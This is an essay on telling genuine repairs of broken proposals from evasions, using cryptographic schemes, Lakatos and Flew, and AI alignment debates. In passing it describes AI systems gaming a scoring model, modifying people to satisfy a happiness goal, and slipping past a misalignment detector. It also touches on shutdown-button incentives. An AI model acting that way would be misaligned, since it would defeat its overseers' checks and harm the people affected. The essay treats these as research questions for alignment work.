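Feussner and Semaev also designed DEFI, which they posted in May 2024. Henry Bambury and Nguyen soon broke it by finding an unusually short vector in a lattice. In November, Feussner presented DEFIv2 in *Revised Digital Signature Scheme* (2024). Its secret vectors are much larger than those the attack can find. He called it "immune to such lattice attacks" and invited people to try to break it.

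The new version lasted about 15 months. Markus Kirschmer, Cong Ling and Ali Sadreddin submitted an attack to a conference in February 2026. In May, Kevin Pucci, apparently unaware of their work, posted solutions to two of the DEFIv2 challenges. Feussner may have been right that the 2024 attack would fail against longer vectors, but an attacker can use any method that recovers the key.

### SNOVA, which keeps changing and keeps advancing

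SNOVA belongs to the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV) family of schemes, which dates from the 1990s. The public key is a set of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are very hard to solve in general, but the signer knows a secret set of inputs for which the quadratic expressions all equal zero, and uses it to find a solution. UOV's signatures can be as short as 96 bytes, but its public keys are very large.

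To shrink the key, SNOVA's designers replaced single numbers with small square tables of numbers. The resulting patterns give attackers more to exploit. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), who include SNOVA's designers, acknowledged in *On the Security of Round 2 SNOVA* that the scheme is the most structured of the UOV candidates and so has the "largest attack surface".

During the first round of NIST's competition, an attack weakened some of SNOVA's parameter sets. The designers updated the parameters, but another attack followed. According to Alagic and colleagues, the sets that survived both attacks were those with the smallest public keys at each security level. They thought the designers could patch the others with little downside. NIST kept SNOVA in the competition in October 2024, but had more doubts about its security than about that of similar schemes because of its novelty and history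 of attacks.

In early 2025, Ran published the "wedge attack", which can expose the secret inputs of schemes in the UOV family. It works especially well when a scheme uses a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0, as SNOVA did. That September, *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* (Le, Bros and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version adapted to SNOVA broke every parameter set in the second round.

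In February 2026 the same group announced an improved attack but a more modest result. Le (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, wrote that the attack reduced the security of 8 of the 11 parameter sets. One set meant for NIST's highest category fell from an estimated 2^310 operations to about 2^181, which is less than even category 3 requires. Critics also revise their claims, but readers could see that the second claim was narrower because both were dated and named the parameters.

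The SNOVA team replied the next day that it agreed with the results and had reached similar ones itself. It expected that adding a few variables to the equations would restore the security of the affected parameter sets, and said that its preferred set, which uses 4 × 4 tables, had withstood every attack considered so far. The team was more cautious about another new attack, from *Cryptanalysis on UOV and its Variants* (Furue and Ikematsu, 2026), which had reduced the security of SNOVA's sets with 2 × 2 tables and of three UOV sets. It said it was investigating possible changes, but thought that proposing new parameters should wait until this attack had been studied further. Waiting was sensible, because designers who don't yet know how far an attack can improve may choose parameters that are still too small.

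In May 2026 NIST advanced SNOVA to the third round. *NIST Narrows the Field* summarises why NIST kept all four UOV schemes: no attack had broken the underlying UOV construction, each scheme still had unbroken parameters, and no other family could match their potential combination of small signatures and speed. SNOVA's team had also proposed parameters that use a number system with an odd number of elements, in which 1 + 1 is not 0. One set that Wang and colleagues presented has a 616-byte public key and a 282-byte signature, whereas a Falcon signature alone is 666 bytes.

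NIST described SNOVA's history of cryptanalysis as "concerning" and wrote that the scheme had not "reached a stable form". It expects all four UOV schemes to take longer than the other candidates and is unlikely to standardise any of them without another round of evaluation.

SNOVA's basic idea is still in the competition, but several versions of it have not survived. Adding variables preserves most of the earlier analysis. The new number system appears to stop the wedge attack, but critics have had much less time to look for attacks specific to it.

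### InstaHide and the missing security claim

An attack could disprove the security claims made for the signature schemes. InstaHide, a method for protecting images used to train neural networks, led to a longer argument because its critics and designers disagreed about what security it was supposed to provide.

Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora proposed InstaHide in 2020 for situations such as hospitals wanting to train a shared model without showing one another their patients' scans. InstaHide blends each private image with several others, some of which may come from a public collection, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values so that the result looks like noise to a person. The model trains on these encoded images.

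The designers invited attacks by publishing 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of the private images. They ignored the signs of the pixel values, which undid much of the final step. They then trained a neural network to identify encoded images that contained the same private image, grouped those, and solved for what each group had in common. The attack is similar in principle to the one on EagleSign, because the private image stays the same across encodings while the material that hides it changes.

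InstaHide nevertheless won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. Carlini criticised the award in an essay on his website, complaining that the designers had never defined privacy precisely enough for anyone to refute their claims. In his account, recovering the images therefore did not settle whether he had broken InstaHide.

Besides publishing the challenge, the designers had shown that blending images without flipping the signs was insecure, and had argued mathematically that a successful attacker would have to solve a hard computational problem. In 2021 they and Samyak Gupta studied a different setting, in which the attacker sees only the updates that each participant sends to the shared model and must reconstruct the encoded images from those updates before decoding them. They reported that some published attacks relied on strong assumptions about what the attacker knows, and that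 a suitable combination of defences made attacks less effective.

Both sides may be right about what they tested. Carlini and colleagues showed that InstaHide does not protect private images from someone who holds many encoded copies, though it may still hinder someone who sees only the updates. But the designers made no precise claim in 2020, so readers can't tell whether they had promised only this weaker protection or retreated to it after the attack.

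InstaHide also received a patch. Xinjian Luo and colleagues found that Carlini's attack failed if the images were first randomly altered, for instance by rotating or cropping them. They then developed a new attack that recovered private images despite these alterations. They published both results together, so there was no period in which people might have trusted the patch.

### Why some repairs lasted

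Falcon's designers made the distribution of signatures independent of the secret vectors. EagleSign-V2 and the perturbed NTRUSign left signatures dependent on the key and hid the dependence with more noise, which an attacker could average out by collecting more signatures. Adding noise can be a legitimate defence if the designer claims security only for a limited number of signatures. The averaging attack on EagleSign-V2 would not have contradicted a claim that covered only the first million signatures, but NIST's competition did not allow such a narrow claim.

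The encryption scheme SIKE published extra information about its secret, and attackers used that information to break it in 2022. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to patch SIKE were ineffective. The signature scheme SQIsign uses related mathematics but does not publish the extra information, so the same attacks don't apply to it.

Changing parameters can also be enough when designers understand exactly what went wrong. SDitH, another candidate in the signature competition, was a few bits weaker than its designers had estimated because the problem an attacker must solve sometimes had several solutions. The designers chose new parameters that kept the expected number of solutions below 1.1. In May 2026, Alagic and colleagues listed SDitH among the nine schemes that reached the third round.

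Both broken versions of EagleSign had security proofs, so having a proof did not reliably distinguish good repairs from bad ones. Falcon benefited from an argument about every possible use of the signatures, which other cryptographers could check and had years to examine. Feussner's argument for DEFIv2 covered only one method of attack.

Good repairs also tended to have drawbacks. Falcon is awkward to implement, EagleSign lost its simplicity, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme rather than accept much larger keys. A patch that addresses a serious attack without drawbacks may still be sound, as SDitH's small correction suggests, but it should be examined closely.

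These cases can't show what fraction of repairs survive. Cryptanalysts publish papers when they break a patched scheme, but a repair that works may get only a sentence in a status report, as SDitH's did. Some patched schemes also seem secure only because nobody has tried very hard to break them, which may be true of EHT and the third EagleSign. Bernstein's count of broken submissions doesn't give a survival rate either, because it leaves out the repaired versions.

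## How can a repair be told from an evasion?

Cryptanalysts found out whether EagleSign-V2 worked by attacking it. Readers of a revised alignment proposal usually can't do that because the system doesn't exist yet, so they have to judge the revision from what its author wrote. Philosophers have faced a similar problem with theories whose supporters keep changing them, and have suggested several tests.

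### A change should take a new risk

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. He knew that a determined supporter can rescue almost any theory by adding an assumption or blaming the measuring instruments. His rule was to accept an added assumption only if it makes the theory more testable. An ad hoc change breaks this rule because it removes a known objection without adding a new testable claim.

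Astronomers made an acceptable change in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. If he had said only that something unknown was pulling on Uranus, nobody could have shown he was wrong.

But a series of risky changes can still fail to produce a successful prediction. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave an imaginary example in his essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). An astronomer finds that a newly discovered planet strays from its predicted path, so he proposes a second planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect. Three years later a bigger telescope finds nothing. He then suggests that a dust cloud is hiding the planet and asks for a satellite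 to detect the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing its instruments and asks for another satellite. Each change makes a testable claim, and none of the claims turns out to be true.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of versions, which he called a research programme. A programme is progressive if each change predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters make changes only to answer objections.

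### What to do with a counterexample

Lakatos had already studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), he imagined a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. Under this formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the others out flat, as if they were made of rubber.

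A picture frame with mitred corners breaks the formula. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Lakatos compares several responses, including these:

- **Monster-barring** means redefining "polyhedron" so that a picture frame isn't one. Campbell, in *Grappling with Monsters*, calls this the most common defence. It saves the formula but teaches nobody why the frame was different.
- **Exception-barring** means restricting the formula to a safe group, such as solids with no dents or holes. The restricted formula is true, but it leaves out many dented solids that also obey the original one.
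- **Lemma-incorporation** means finding the step of the proof that fails and writing it into the theorem. The hole in the frame prevents anyone from stretching its remaining faces flat, so the new theorem covers only solids that pass this test.

The improved theorem could still fail, and it fails for a small cube sitting in the middle of one face of a larger cube. This solid passes the stretching test, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3 instead of 2. The face around the small cube is a ring, and a later step of the proof works only for faces without holes. Mathematicians can add that condition too, and they then know more about when the formula holds.

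A defender of Christiano's approval-directed agent has the same options when a critic describes a fraud that Hugh would miss. He could say that a person who misses a fraud hasn't really considered the plan "at length", which is monster-barring because it redefines the phrase to exclude the counterexample. Or he could say that the proposal assumes Hugh can detect any fraud Arthur might recommend. The second reply admits a weakness, but it gives the critic a definite assumption to examine.

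### Death by qualification

In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew applied a related test to religious belief. Two explorers find a clearing that looks partly like a garden, and one believes a gardener tends it. They build a fence, patrol with bloodhounds and keep watch at night, but nobody appears. After each test the believer adds a qualification, until the gardener is invisible and has no smell. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew describes a bold hypothesis "killed by inches, the death by a thousand qualifications", in a passage reprinted in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*.

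Flew accepted some qualifications. H. G. Wells's invisible man could not be seen but was like other men in every other way, so calling him a man still meant something. Flew also warned that someone may qualify a claim until nothing remains "without noticing that he has done so", which means a proposer can evade criticism in good faith.

*Antony Flew on religious language* recounts that Flew ended by asking believers what would have to happen for them to accept that they were wrong. Christiano answered a similar question when he said what would largely convince him that amplification was doomed.

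The theologian Basil Mitchell replied to Flew with a story about a resistance fighter who trusts a stranger claiming to be on his side. When the fighter later sees the stranger apparently helping the police, he keeps trusting him but admits that what he saw counts against the stranger. Similarly, a proposer can accept that an objection has force without abandoning the idea.

### Can anyone apply these tests in time?

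Critics of Lakatos objected that his test works only in hindsight. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* explains that a scientist can't tell whether a programme is in a temporary lull or has begun to degenerate. In the volume that contained Lakatos's essay, Paul Feyerabend asked why scientists who may wait for a programme to recover shouldn't wait a little longer.

Lakatos accepted that no rule could determine when a scientist should abandon a research programme. He thought people should treat young programmes leniently, and that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating one in the hope that it would recover. But the scientist must not deny the programme's poor record, and others may consider that record when they decide what to publish or fund.

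This answer lets outsiders check today whether a proposal's author has admitted what happened to the last version, even if they don't know whether the next one will work. It doesn't provide what most people wanted, which was a rule for deciding which programmes to abandon.

### Four questions to ask about a patch

These tests suggest four questions:

1. Does the patch name the cause of the fault, as lemma-incorporation does?
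2. Does it claim anything new that could fail?
3. What does it give up?
4. Did its author concede that the old version was broken?

The table applies them to the compensating payment for shutdown, the 2025 revision of debate and the second version of EagleSign.

| Question | Compensating payment | Prover-estimator debate | EagleSign-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fault | The agent expected a different score depending on whether anyone pressed the button. | An honest debater may know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the false step. | The team saw that signatures leaked the key, but still multiplied the mask by a secret. |
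| New claim | The agent will pay nothing to change the chance of a press. | An estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover. | Signatures no longer reveal the key. |
| What it gives up | The agent's reason to keep the button working | Questions whose best arguments are unstable | Some of the simplicity that was the scheme's selling point |
| Concession | Yes, with a proof that badly chosen payments fail | Yes, debate's own supporters published the counterexample. | In effect, by announcing that the leak was fixed |

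EagleSign-V2 does badly only on the first question, but that was the one that mattered. It was a bad repair rather than an evasion, because the team made a claim precise enough for Tibouchi to refute and then conceded the flaw.

The compensating payment also satisfied its theorem but introduced a new fault. The questions are mainly useful for judging whether other people can learn from a change, and are much less reliable for predicting whether the change will work.

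An evasion would do badly on nearly every row. Suppose Christiano's defender says that Hugh was always going to have auditors, but doesn't say how many frauds they would catch. The defender has not named a cause, made a claim that could fail, or admitted that the auditors would add to the cost. He also doesn't concede that an earlier version was broken, because he says the auditors were always part of the proposal.

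### How much room does an early idea need?

A strict reader could use these questions to reject good ideas too soon. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom that contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism, and Lakatos thought physicists were right to pursue it anyway. The model implied that certain spectral lines that people had attributed to hydrogen came from helium. An experimenter then found them in a tube of helium. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that a ratio between the helium and hydrogen lines was 4.0016, when according to Bohr it should have been exactly 4.

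Bohr answered that he had simplified the calculation by treating the nucleus as if it never moved. When he allowed for its movement, his formula gave 4.00163, and he had no spare number to adjust to get that result. An alignment researcher might say something similar about Hugh and his auditors, and on its own such an answer sounds like an excuse. Bohr could defend his model this way because he could also say exactly what difference the omission made.

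Most early alignment proposals can't include a figure like that, and demanding one would be unreasonable. Refuting one formulation also doesn't refute the idea behind it. In 2002, cryptanalysts broke the revised NSS, a signature scheme based on NTRU lattices, but Falcon is now a good signature scheme built on the same kind of lattice.

But Falcon's designers could learn from the earlier failures because everybody knew which formula had leaked and how. If the inventors of NSS had insisted that Gentry and Szydlo misunderstood them, later designers would have had less to learn from. Letting supporters revise an idea is worthwhile only if they say what went wrong each time. Otherwise they may revise it for ten years without improving it, and nobody will be able to tell.

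### Did Yudkowsky criticise a proposal its author had replaced?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that fairly simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy.

Yudkowsky quoted the passage in a draft book chapter in 2006. Alongside it, he told a story about an army neural network that was meant to find camouflaged tanks but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. He asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

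In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He argued that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy would recognise people better than any human does, so smiley faces would not fool it. He also said he had replaced the idea in 2004 with a design that never stops learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements.

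Yudkowsky (2006) replied that informal proposals allow "cheap" answers to criticism, such as saying that one's own algorithm won't have the problem. Hibbard had not shown him an algorithm that avoided it. Yudkowsky wrote that if critics may never assume a poor implementation, he could claim that safe AI needs only a computer program and dismiss the choice of program as a detail. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 versions of Hibbard's proposal, asked which of his old ideas Hibbard now rejected, and offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's response.

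Hibbard did reject hard-wiring, although he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version and listed six conditions for it. One was that the AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. He added that if Yudkowsky saw no difference between the versions, criticising the later one would be fairer and would make Yudkowsky's argument look stronger.

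Yudkowsky then criticised the 2004 version directly, saying that an AI that wanted people's agreement might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but said this was the wrong question. Suppose an AI's training data consists of three pictures of human smiles labelled as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled as bad. One rule that fits all fifteen pictures counts a smiley face as a smile, and another doesn't. Being more intelligent won't let the AI work out which rule the programmers wanted, unless something in its design or training favours that rule.

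Yudkowsky still kept the 2001 passage in his chapter because he thought outsiders would find it clearer than anything in the 2004 paper. He promised a footnote about the change.

Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a general framework, so one bad algorithm can't refute it. He added that nearly all people agree about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify humans the same way. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth.

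Hibbard's complaint about fairness was reasonable. Yudkowsky had a good argument against the newer version, and readers would have learned more from seeing it in the chapter than from a footnote saying the proposal had changed. He also claimed to have found a general problem, but a story about one tank detector doesn't prove that every such system must fail.

Yudkowsky had the better argument about the revision itself. Hibbard made the 2004 change because the world would keep changing, and he identified nothing that would stop an AI from learning the wrong rule in the first place. His later defence allowed for any algorithm, "known or yet unknown", that fits the framework, and critics cannot test a claim about algorithms that nobody has invented.

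Six years later Hibbard published a much more useful revision, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). In it he admitted that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said the error affected the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions of his idea, named the paper that replaced them, and credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, which he now called moot.

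Yudkowsky had already come close to this objection in 2003. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted, he said that an AI seeking happy expressions could achieve its goal with "euphoride", apparently a drug, as well as with tiny mannequins. Hibbard's answer about accurate recognition does not address the drug, because the AI would be changing real people whom it recognised correctly. The two men might have agreed sooner if they had argued about the drug in 2006.

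### Did the pessimists change their own claims?

Critics can also revise their position after the evidence changes. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accused Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of failing to acknowledge such a change.

Barnett accepted that the three had always distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that cares about them. But he said they had also expected trouble with the separate task of writing an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. Developers could consult such a function whenever they liked, whereas an AI that merely understands people might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 could already answer moral questions sensibly and follow the intention behind an instruction. Barnett thought this should make the three more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about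 people or that alignment was easy.

He had quotations to support him. In 2016 Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made them harder to put into an AI's preferences. Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper, which said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Both replies show that the distinction between understanding and caring was old, but Barnett had already granted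 that, so neither fully answered his charge.

After Barnett distinguished the function from mere understanding, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered the function an important part of the problem. Barnett responded with a 2017 Arbital page that asks for a function from a physical description of the universe to "our true intended notion of value", and says that having one "probably solves the whole problem". The page is strong evidence that somebody at MIRI considered some function of this kind important. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 is such a function, because GPT-4 judges written descriptions, and does so about as well as an ordinary person. Soares also denied that GPT-4's answers were in the right form to guide a superintelligence.

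MIRI's side made some concessions. Bensinger said they should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, and Barnett quoted an admission that AI had mastered language earlier than expected. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this would test their disagreement only indirectly.

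The fourth question is hard to answer here because the two sides disagree about what the old version was. MIRI's writings from before 2018 describe both difficulties but not how much each contributed to the danger. Readers had reason to become much more optimistic after GPT-4 if they had thought that specifying values was half the problem, but not if they had always thought it was 1%. Martin Randall, a commenter, noted that Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster has 43 items and that Barnett's post addresses part of one. Pessimists, like proposers, can keep their conclusion after losing an argument, provided they say which one they lost.

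Barnett's own position had a gap too. He suggested that developers could use a model like GPT-4 to score another AI's actions during training, if they also solved inner alignment. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what solving inner alignment meant here. The trained AI might aim for whatever the scoring model rates highly, for what that model would rate highly when working normally, or for what is actually good for people. Barnett chose the second meaning. Kokotajlo then described an AI that finds a harmful piece of text that happens to fool the scoring model into rating it highly. Nobody has tampered with the scoring model, so an AI with Barnett's chosen aim would produce the text. Barnett might have an answer, but he would have to change the scoring model or the aim, and everyone could see which one he had changed.

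## What does it show if critics fall silent after many revisions?

A proposer may admit every fault, explain its cause and publish a dated repair each time. If the objections stop after several rounds, only the latest version has survived, since critics broke all the earlier ones, though his supporters will probably say that the proposal has survived years of criticism. He kept revising until nobody could fault the result, and he would have stopped there whether it was sound or merely had flaws that these critics couldn't find. This selection effect makes the surviving version look better than it is.

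### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of the versions a proposer might write have a serious flaw. Critics find the flaw in half of those, and they never reject a sound version. Out of 100 versions, critics reject 45 of the 90 flawed ones and pass the other 45, along with all 10 sound ones. Of the 55 versions that pass, 45 are flawed, so passing lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 90% to about 82%.

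Suppose the proposer tries again after each break, and each new version has the same chance of being flawed, independent of earlier versions. Critics break each version with probability 0.45, so they break five in a row with probability 0.45^5, or about 2%. The proposer therefore has about a 98% chance of producing a version that critics don't break within five attempts. That version has an 82% chance of being flawed, the same as if the first attempt had passed.

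Treating each version as a fresh draw ignores that a proposer may learn from his mistakes. If each patch halves the chance of a flaw, the third version has a 22.5% chance of being flawed instead of 90%, and if it passes, that chance falls to about 13%. Critics may also get tired. If they find only a quarter of flaws, a version with the original 90% chance of being flawed still has about an 87% chance after it passes.

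A patch can also hide a flaw instead of removing it. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes developers whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they discard each model that fails and try another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train a model until it passes, the chance is more likely to stay at 10%, because in this example a slight adjustment is enough to get a misaligned model past the test.

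The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob announces the sentence in advance on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation without needing to know French. Similarly, a proposer who reads an objection and rewrites the paragraph may have answered it without the understanding it was meant to test, and may not realise this.

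| What each new version does | Share of flaws that critics find | Chance that a version that passes is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh | 50% | 82% |
| Starts afresh | 25% | 87% |
| Halves the chance of a flaw (third version) | 50% | 13% |
| Hides any flaw from the critics | None | 90% |

All four rows end with the same silence, so a reader has to examine the patches to find out which row applies.

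### What repeated breaks say about the designer

The example leaves out that real flaws differ in seriousness, that a version can have several, and that critics sometimes claim a break that turns out to be wrong. Most importantly, it takes the 90% as known. In practice people have to estimate it, and each break is evidence about how good the designer's method is.

Suppose someone has no idea how often critics will break a designer's work, so they treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If critics have broken b of n versions, the rule of succession gives a probability of (b + 1)/(n + 2) that they will break the next one. After four breaks in four versions, this is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with a constant 45% in the worked example. The rule doesn't account for anything the designer has learned, so it is a starting point for someone who knows only the record.

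A bad record also makes critics' later silence less reassuring. Suppose the 90% is an average over two equally common kinds of designer. Half use a method that produces flawed versions 80% of the time, and the other half use one that can never work. After critics break four of a designer's versions, the chance that his method can never work has risen from 50% to about 71%. If his fifth version passes, there is still about an 89% chance that it is flawed, compared with 82% for a version that passed first time. A commenter on the misalignment post made a similar point about alignment ideas, whose chances of success are probably not independent. If alignment is easy, many of them may work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will.

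Security specialists disagree about how much a product's past vulnerabilities indicate about its current security. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) argued that a long history of bugs doesn't show that a product is less secure than others now. He preferred to look at who had audited the product, how thoroughly, and how complex the remaining flaws were. Crispin Cowan replied on the same mailing list that past vulnerabilities are a very good predictor of future ones. In his view, a product's security changes only after an outside intervention, such as a new maintainer or a developer learning about security, and even then gradually.

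Christey's questions help distinguish a designer who is improving from one who is only persistent. The attack on EagleSign's second version needed billions of signatures, compared with hundreds for the first, so the team had made some progress even though both versions failed.

### The same problem with test data

Statisticians have studied a similar problem. Someone building a predictor usually sets aside part of her data, called a holdout, to test the finished predictor on examples not used to build it. If she keeps revising the predictor after each test, she gradually fits it to the holdout, which is then no longer a fair test.

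*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who makes this mistake. She has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no predictor's true accuracy can exceed 50%. She keeps the measurements that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then builds a predictor from the 500 strongest by majority vote. It appears to be more than 63% accurate on both sets because the measurements she kept happened to match the labels in both. By chance alone, about one measurement in twenty, or roughly 500 of the 10,000, should pass her filter.

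Their remedy puts a program, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the holdout. She asks for some average, such as her predictor's accuracy. If the training and holdout figures roughly agree, the program reports only that. If they don't, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit, after which it stops answering. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, or fitting a predictor to accidents in the data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method, points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

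A second method, SparseValidate, reports only pass or fail and limits the number of failures. Ten checks with at most two failures can produce 56 different sequences of answers, compared with 1,024 if there is no limit. The chance that the holdout misleads the analyst grows at most in proportion to the number of possible sequences. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 for a predictor chosen in advance, it is at most 56 in 10,000 for one chosen after those ten answers. Each failure gives her information she can use to fit the holdout, so frequent failures make a test unreliable much faster than frequent passes do.

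Critics of alignment proposals usually publish the whole objection, which tells the proposer far more than a pass or a fail would. They have a good reason to do so, since a proposer can't fix a flaw that nobody has explained. But they could withhold some counterexamples. The cryptographer with the three envelopes let the amateur take only one of his attacks. If the amateur had returned with a cipher that withstood the two attacks he hadn't seen, that would have been much better evidence than withstanding the one he had read.

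But the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to arguments. It requires holdout examples drawn at random from the same population as future cases. Counterexamples are whatever critics happened to think of, and nobody can draw a random sample of the situations a superintelligence would face. Dwork and colleagues note that the only safe approach previously known was to collect a fresh holdout each time. For a proposal, that would mean recruiting critics who took no part in the earlier rounds. They would help but be less independent than fresh data, because people who have read the same papers tend to overlook the same things.

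### When patching does use up the flaws

Evidence from software suggests that a long series of patches can make a product safer. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, over 7.5 years starting in May 1998. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 87 of which had been in the code from the start. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40. Progress was slow, since people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of those they found.

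The decline could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. This matters because *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that for Mozilla's software the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. An earlier study, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Later evidence favours Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write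 more secure code.

These findings fit together if patching removes old flaws while new code brings new ones. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first. A fix to one line left the rest as it was, so earlier searches of the rest still counted. But 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities arrived in later code. The code added in version 2.4, which included encryption software, had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. (Security software may simply attract more searchers.)

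A revised alignment proposal, like a tweaked cipher, keeps the benefit of earlier scrutiny only if most of it stays the same.

Even with OpenBSD's record, its remaining flaws could still be found. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in it that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The flaw must have been there during most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. One old bug is consistent with their estimate that about a third were still undiscovered, but human reviewers had missed this one for decades before a new kind of critic, an AI model, found it. Anthropic at first gave only about 50 organisations access to the model, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

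### Who can afford to continue?

Critics may also stop because they run out of time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proposer can write a patch in a day and a critic needs a month to break it. After a year, the critic has broken twelve versions and the proposer has spent twelve days replacing them. The thirteenth version goes unrefuted because the critic has other work to do. The difference can be larger in an informal debate, where a patch may be a single sentence but the critic has to work out what it implies for the whole plan.

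AI is making some kinds of criticism much easier. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models the source code of real cryptographic schemes and asked them to write working attacks. (Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the models.) Of 49 schemes with known practical breaks, the weakest model broke 32 and the strongest broke 42. The models may have read about some of the attacks they used, but the researchers checked the models' work and found that many of the successful attacks took a different route from the known ones.

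The other 142 schemes are a better test of what critics' silence means, because Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on them. Each model broke 6 to 12 of them at full strength, or roughly 4% to 8%. Two models independently recovered the full key of the encryption scheme SpoC with the same two queries. Some of these schemes had probably gone unbroken only because few people had studied them.

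Prizes don't guarantee that silence is informative either. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered $10,000 for each of its harder challenges based on the McEliece encryption scheme. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest challenge solved was rated at 83 bits. In 2026 Saarinen solved one rated at 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop, using an attack he developed with AI. The ratings assume a crude search for the key. His attack works only for particular parameters, so it doesn't threaten the standardised version of McEliece. Still, in 2024 a reader might have taken the lack of solutions as evidence that the unsolved challenges were hard.

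Silence from better critics is stronger evidence that a proposal is sound. In the first worked example, where 90% of versions are flawed, critics must find about 89% of flaws before a version that passes is more likely to be sound than flawed. If they find 95%, a version that passes has about a 31% chance of being flawed. The strongest model scored 86% on the known breaks, which is close to 89%, but people had already found those flaws, so the score is a poor guide to how many undiscovered ones the model would catch.

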